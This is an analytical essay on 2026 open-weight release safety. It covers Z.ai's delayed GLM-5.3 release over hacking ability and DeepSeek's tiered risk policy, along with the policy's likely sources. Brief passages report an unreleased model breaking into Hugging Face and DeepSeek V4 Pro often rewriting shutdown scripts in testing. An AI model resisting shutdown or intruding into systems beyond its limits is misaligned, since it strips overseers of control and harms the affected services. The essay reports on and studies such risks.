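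The order of events in 2026 suggests that Anthropic's example wasn't enough on its own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected defenders |
| 13 June | Z.ai gives GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 7 July | Reuters reports that China's commerce ministry met Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance about limits on advanced models |
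| 8 July | CAISI completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July | An unreleased OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face |
| 14 August | Z.ai gives GLM-5.3 to security partners |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |

Z.ai had known about Mythos for weeks when it published GLM-5.2. It released the model in two steps only three days apart, and Dataconomy describes the first as access for subscribers to its paid coding plan. Z.ai therefore already had a commercial routine for staged release that it could adapt for safety.

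Several things changed between June and August. One was the model, which improved a great deal. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, before Mythos. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of working attacks, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the skill as having "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, so only the size of the improvement can have surprised it. That kind of internal alarm would lead a company to act without any outside example.

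Pressure from outside had also grown. CAISI had reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, and the break-in at Hugging Face had provided a real example of the danger. The Chinese ministry may have asked for caution too. But Alibaba attended the same reported meeting and published the weights of a Max-tier model in August, apparently without a similar safety delay. If the ministry made a request, the two companies didn't act on it in the same way.

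Other Chinese developers could read about Mythos and gpt-oss as easily as Z.ai could, so access to Western examples can't explain why Z.ai acted first. Z.ai had the strongest open-weight model for hacking, and its leaders had shown more public concern about advanced AI than their rivals had. Most plausibly, the model's results prompted the delay, and Z.ai drew on American releases when deciding how to organise and describe it. Z.ai's own statement supports the first part of this explanation, but the evidence for the second is mainly the timing and the choice of a few words.

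### How much the delay cost

Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai could check who used the sensitive functions on its own service, but the check became mostly ineffective once anyone could download the weights.

Two weeks is also short by the standards of computer security, where researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai and its partners had found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including more than 1,000 of medium or high risk. Some were in Windows, Android and macOS. Z.ai had these results at launch, so the partners must have started before 14 August, and software makers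 may have had more than two weeks to respond.

Z.ai's named partners were two Chinese universities and six Chinese security groups, while Anthropic's included the American companies that make much of the affected software. Chinese law may explain part of this difference, because since 2021 it has barred people from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Z.ai could copy the idea of giving defenders a head start, but it couldn't freely form a similar international group.

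Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, as planned, after what it called two extra weeks of safety assessment, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Z.ai had announced the release date before the review was over, and the public never learned what result would have changed it. The model may have passed, so keeping to the date doesn't show that the review was a formality. The delay was about an eighth of the four-month gap that Epoch AI estimated between the best open and closed models, a real but limited sacrifice in a fast market.

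The licence may have a more lasting effect. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the licence as MIT, which has no such condition, but Li's description is more specific and comes from the company. The rule would cover the largest cloud providers but wouldn't stop a criminal from running the model privately.

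### What DeepSeek's policy requires

DeepSeek published its 12-page *Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the Transparency Center on its website. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes it as the company's internal framework for assessing four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, and loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself.

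For each danger, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so, which presents a different risk from one that does. DeepSeek also records how severe and likely the harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the model would add to existing risk, alone and together with other releases.

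DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. It does this separately for each danger.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse red lines, apply safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
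| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin below the red lines and get the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement for this margin and sets no fixed numbers, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company also hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models, so outsiders may see only the conclusion.

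Approval to offer a model online doesn't cover publishing its weights. Before an open release, DeepSeek must test the model again without its server-side filters. 程 lists this test among the conditions for L2, but according to 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it applies to every model DeepSeek wants to release openly. The wider rule makes more sense, since an L1 model also loses its filters when someone downloads it.

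The same problem affected R1, whose score on harmful requests fell sharply when DeepSeek switched off its filter in 2025. Under the new policy, DeepSeek would have to consider the lower score when deciding whether to publish the weights. It has also promised to confirm the assessment in future model cards, list the dangers it covered, summarize the results, and give the reasons for release.

### A model that leads only in hacking

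Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is mediocre in three areas but excellent at hacking. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | New DeepSeek model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 70 | 48 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 41 | L1 |
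| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 30 | L1 |
| Average | 51 | 64 | 48 | Not used |

The new model is less dangerous on average than the best open one, but DeepSeek would still have to follow the L3 rule for cyberattacks, because weakness in other areas doesn't make a model's cyberattack ability safer. DeepSeek could offer the model online after a separate assessment, with filters and monitoring. To publish the weights, it would need to show that even an unfiltered copy stayed safely below the red line for cyberattacks, and the ethics committee would have to agree.

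According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk were unacceptable. Reducing the hacking score from 72 to 65 would move the model to L2, and a score of 58 would move it to L1. The reduction would have to come from changes to the weights themselves.

The tier can also fall without any change to the model. If a rival later published an open model that scored 75 while the best closed model reached 85, DeepSeek's model, with its score of 72, would drop to L1. As with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Chinese models, each release could then make the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek's estimate of combined risk could reveal this problem, but the tiers don't depend on that estimate.

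Real models may be hard to place in DeepSeek's scheme. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 by less than a percentage point on CyberGym, which would suggest L3, but its lower rank on ExploitBench would suggest L2. Whoever chooses the tests and the comparison models will therefore have considerable power over the result.

### Where DeepSeek's wording could have come from

DeepSeek names one source, the red-line categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* (the Framework), which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory published together. The table compares DeepSeek's policy with the Framework and three other possible sources.

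| Part of DeepSeek's policy | EU Code of Practice | Western company frameworks | The Framework and its publishers' tests | Chinese ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risk" | Same term | Usually "severe" or "catastrophic" risk | "Frontier risk"; Concordia also uses "systemic risk" | "Ethics risk" |
| Four risk areas | Nearly the same four, in a different order | Similar four in the same order in OpenAI's 2023 framework | Same areas and order in Concordia's test of DeepSeek | No similar list |
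| Red lines | Limits that each company sets | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Red lines, which DeepSeek cites | None |
| Tiers based on rival models | Lighter checks for models as safe as an assessed one | OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models | Green, yellow and red zones based on danger | None |
| Committee of at least seven | No required number | Various internal safety bodies | General guidance on governance | Same minimum number |
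| Published reasons for release | Similar reasoning in a report to regulators | System cards | No known close match | None |

The wording of DeepSeek's document and the order of its risks suggest different sources. "Systemic risk" and "harmful manipulation" are both terms from the EU Code. DeepSeek also called its document a summary, and the Code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks in some circumstances. But the Code lists weapons first, then loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. DeepSeek starts with cyberattacks, followed by chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

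Concordia AI had used the same order a week earlier in its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although it counted chemical and biological risks separately. It also called its report on that test a "systemic risk assessment". Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests began with hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion, then covered several dangers related to loss of control. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy.

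Four items can appear in 24 orders, so two random lists would match about 4% of the time. But a writer may naturally put loss of control last, after misuse by people, which leaves six possible orders for the other three items and raises the chance of a match to about 17%. The shared order is therefore a useful clue but far from proof. CAICT's January 2026 report had also repeated OpenAI's first list, so DeepSeek could have found the same categories there.

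DeepSeek may have taken the European terms directly from the AI Act, since the Act's strictest duties could apply to a larger successor to V3. Concordia could also have passed the terms on, since the European AI Office selected it in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on outside testing. The published text fits both explanations, but DeepSeek's drafts or its staff's recollections could show which is correct.

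According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), DeepSeek writes that people usually call these dangers systemic or frontier risks, and then uses "systemic risk" for both. DeepSeek thus treats the European term and the one in the Framework's title as equivalent, which is a small clue that whoever wrote the sentence had seen both terms.

The planned model cards show a similar mixture. DeepSeek promises to give the model's identity, technical properties, distribution channels and licence, intended uses and limits, and training data. The EU Code's documentation form covers most of these subjects in the same order. The usual Hugging Face template also goes from identity to uses to training data, and it covers limitations. DeepSeek could have combined the two or simply chosen a sensible order.

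Matches with Western companies are even harder to interpret. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had explained how its work fits the Code, which independent experts had drafted based partly on company practice. A phrase that both OpenAI and the Code use could have reached DeepSeek from either.

### A committee with Chinese rules behind it

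The ethics committee has the clearest domestic origin. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek requires the committee to have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. This matches China's 2023 science ethics rules, and the same term, "science and technology ethics committee", appears in both.

The match is incomplete because the 2023 rules also call for members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek draws its committee members from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when it considers them necessary. The committee may satisfy the rules in practice, but the published description doesn't guarantee an outside member.

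DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that manage releases, which has a parallel in Europe. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that the Code divides responsibility for risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DeepSeek's committee both supervises the policy and carries it out, which the Code treats as separate responsibilities. The committee includes product staff, who know how people will use the model but may have a commercial interest in releasing it.

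The industry pledge of December 2024, another Chinese document, could explain why DeepSeek wrote a policy at all. In it, DeepSeek promised to set its own risk limits, inform the public about risks and take precautions when releasing open models, and the new policy covers all three. However, the pledge doesn't explain the policy's European vocabulary or why the policy came two years later.

### What the Framework took from the West

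The only source DeepSeek names is Chinese, but parts of the Framework have Western precedents. Concordia has noted that the Framework resembles company frameworks elsewhere, and its red lines may draw partly on the list that Chinese and Western scientists wrote together in Beijing in 2024.

Persuasion is the most useful item to trace because it wasn't on the Beijing list. Concordia and the laboratory included it in the Framework's first version in July 2025. They could have drawn on OpenAI's original framework, the EU Code (whose final text came out earlier that month), or Chinese officials' longstanding concern about public opinion.

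The first version of the Framework starts with identifying risks and setting thresholds, then covers risk analysis, evaluation and reduction, and ends with governance. This sequence resembles ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks of any kind. In February 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI had published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which has similar stages and almost the same title. The title consists of ordinary terms in the field, so a citation in the Chinese document would be much better evidence of influence than the shared words.

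The likely path is that Western companies developed the idea of danger thresholds, Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory adapted it, and DeepSeek applied their version to open weights. A direct citation supports the last step. The evidence that the idea came from Western companies is weaker, consisting of close precedents and Concordia's acknowledgement of a resemblance. This path relies on published documents and an organisation in regular contact with both sides, and it doesn't require any agreement between governments.

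DeepSeek and Z.ai also had a recent connection through Concordia. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia wrote guidance that recommends a larger safety margin for open weights, and DeepSeek's policy the following month also uses a safety margin. No other leading Chinese developer is known to have such close ties to Concordia, and none has published a comparable policy. But a company that already worries about safety is more likely to seek Concordia's help, so the same concern may have led to both the contact and the policy.

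### A policy that DeepSeek hasn't used yet

DeepSeek published its policy three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model. Chinese reports mention the two announcements together. Three days is very little time to write 12 pages, set up a committee and agree on release rules, so Amodei's announcement could have affected the policy's publication date but probably not its content.

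DeepSeek had probably been working on these risks for longer. DIGITIMES cites a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. No details of its scope or timing were available. If the report was right, DeepSeek had a safety practice before it had a public policy, so the policy is better evidence of when the company chose to disclose its safety work than of when that work began.

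DeepSeek may have had a commercial reason to publish its policy. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, told DIGITIMES that American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money, while Chinese companies often stay quiet to protect market confidence. DeepSeek was reportedly raising a large sum from investors in November 2026. A published policy could reassure those investors, as well as foreign customers who had read about its models' poor safety results.

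By 5 December 2026, DeepSeek had not applied the policy to a release. It would probably have placed its current model, V4 Pro, in L1, because Concordia found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best open and the best closed models in every area Concordia tested. The same report found that V4 Pro often rewrote shutdown scripts and was easy to misuse without guardrails. Those findings would count in the ordinary safety assessment, but they wouldn't make the committee's approval necessary.

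DeepSeek's licensing will give an early sign of how closely the company follows its own policy. The company says its licence and terms of use cover the dangers named in the policy, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't prohibit harmful uses. It could add separate terms for downloaded models, return to a licence that restricts use, or leave the contradiction in place.

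刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek would face that conflict if it built the best open model for hacking, as Z.ai did in August. Under its policy, DeepSeek would then have to delay or withhold weights that would win it users around the world, while a rival with no such policy could publish a similar model.
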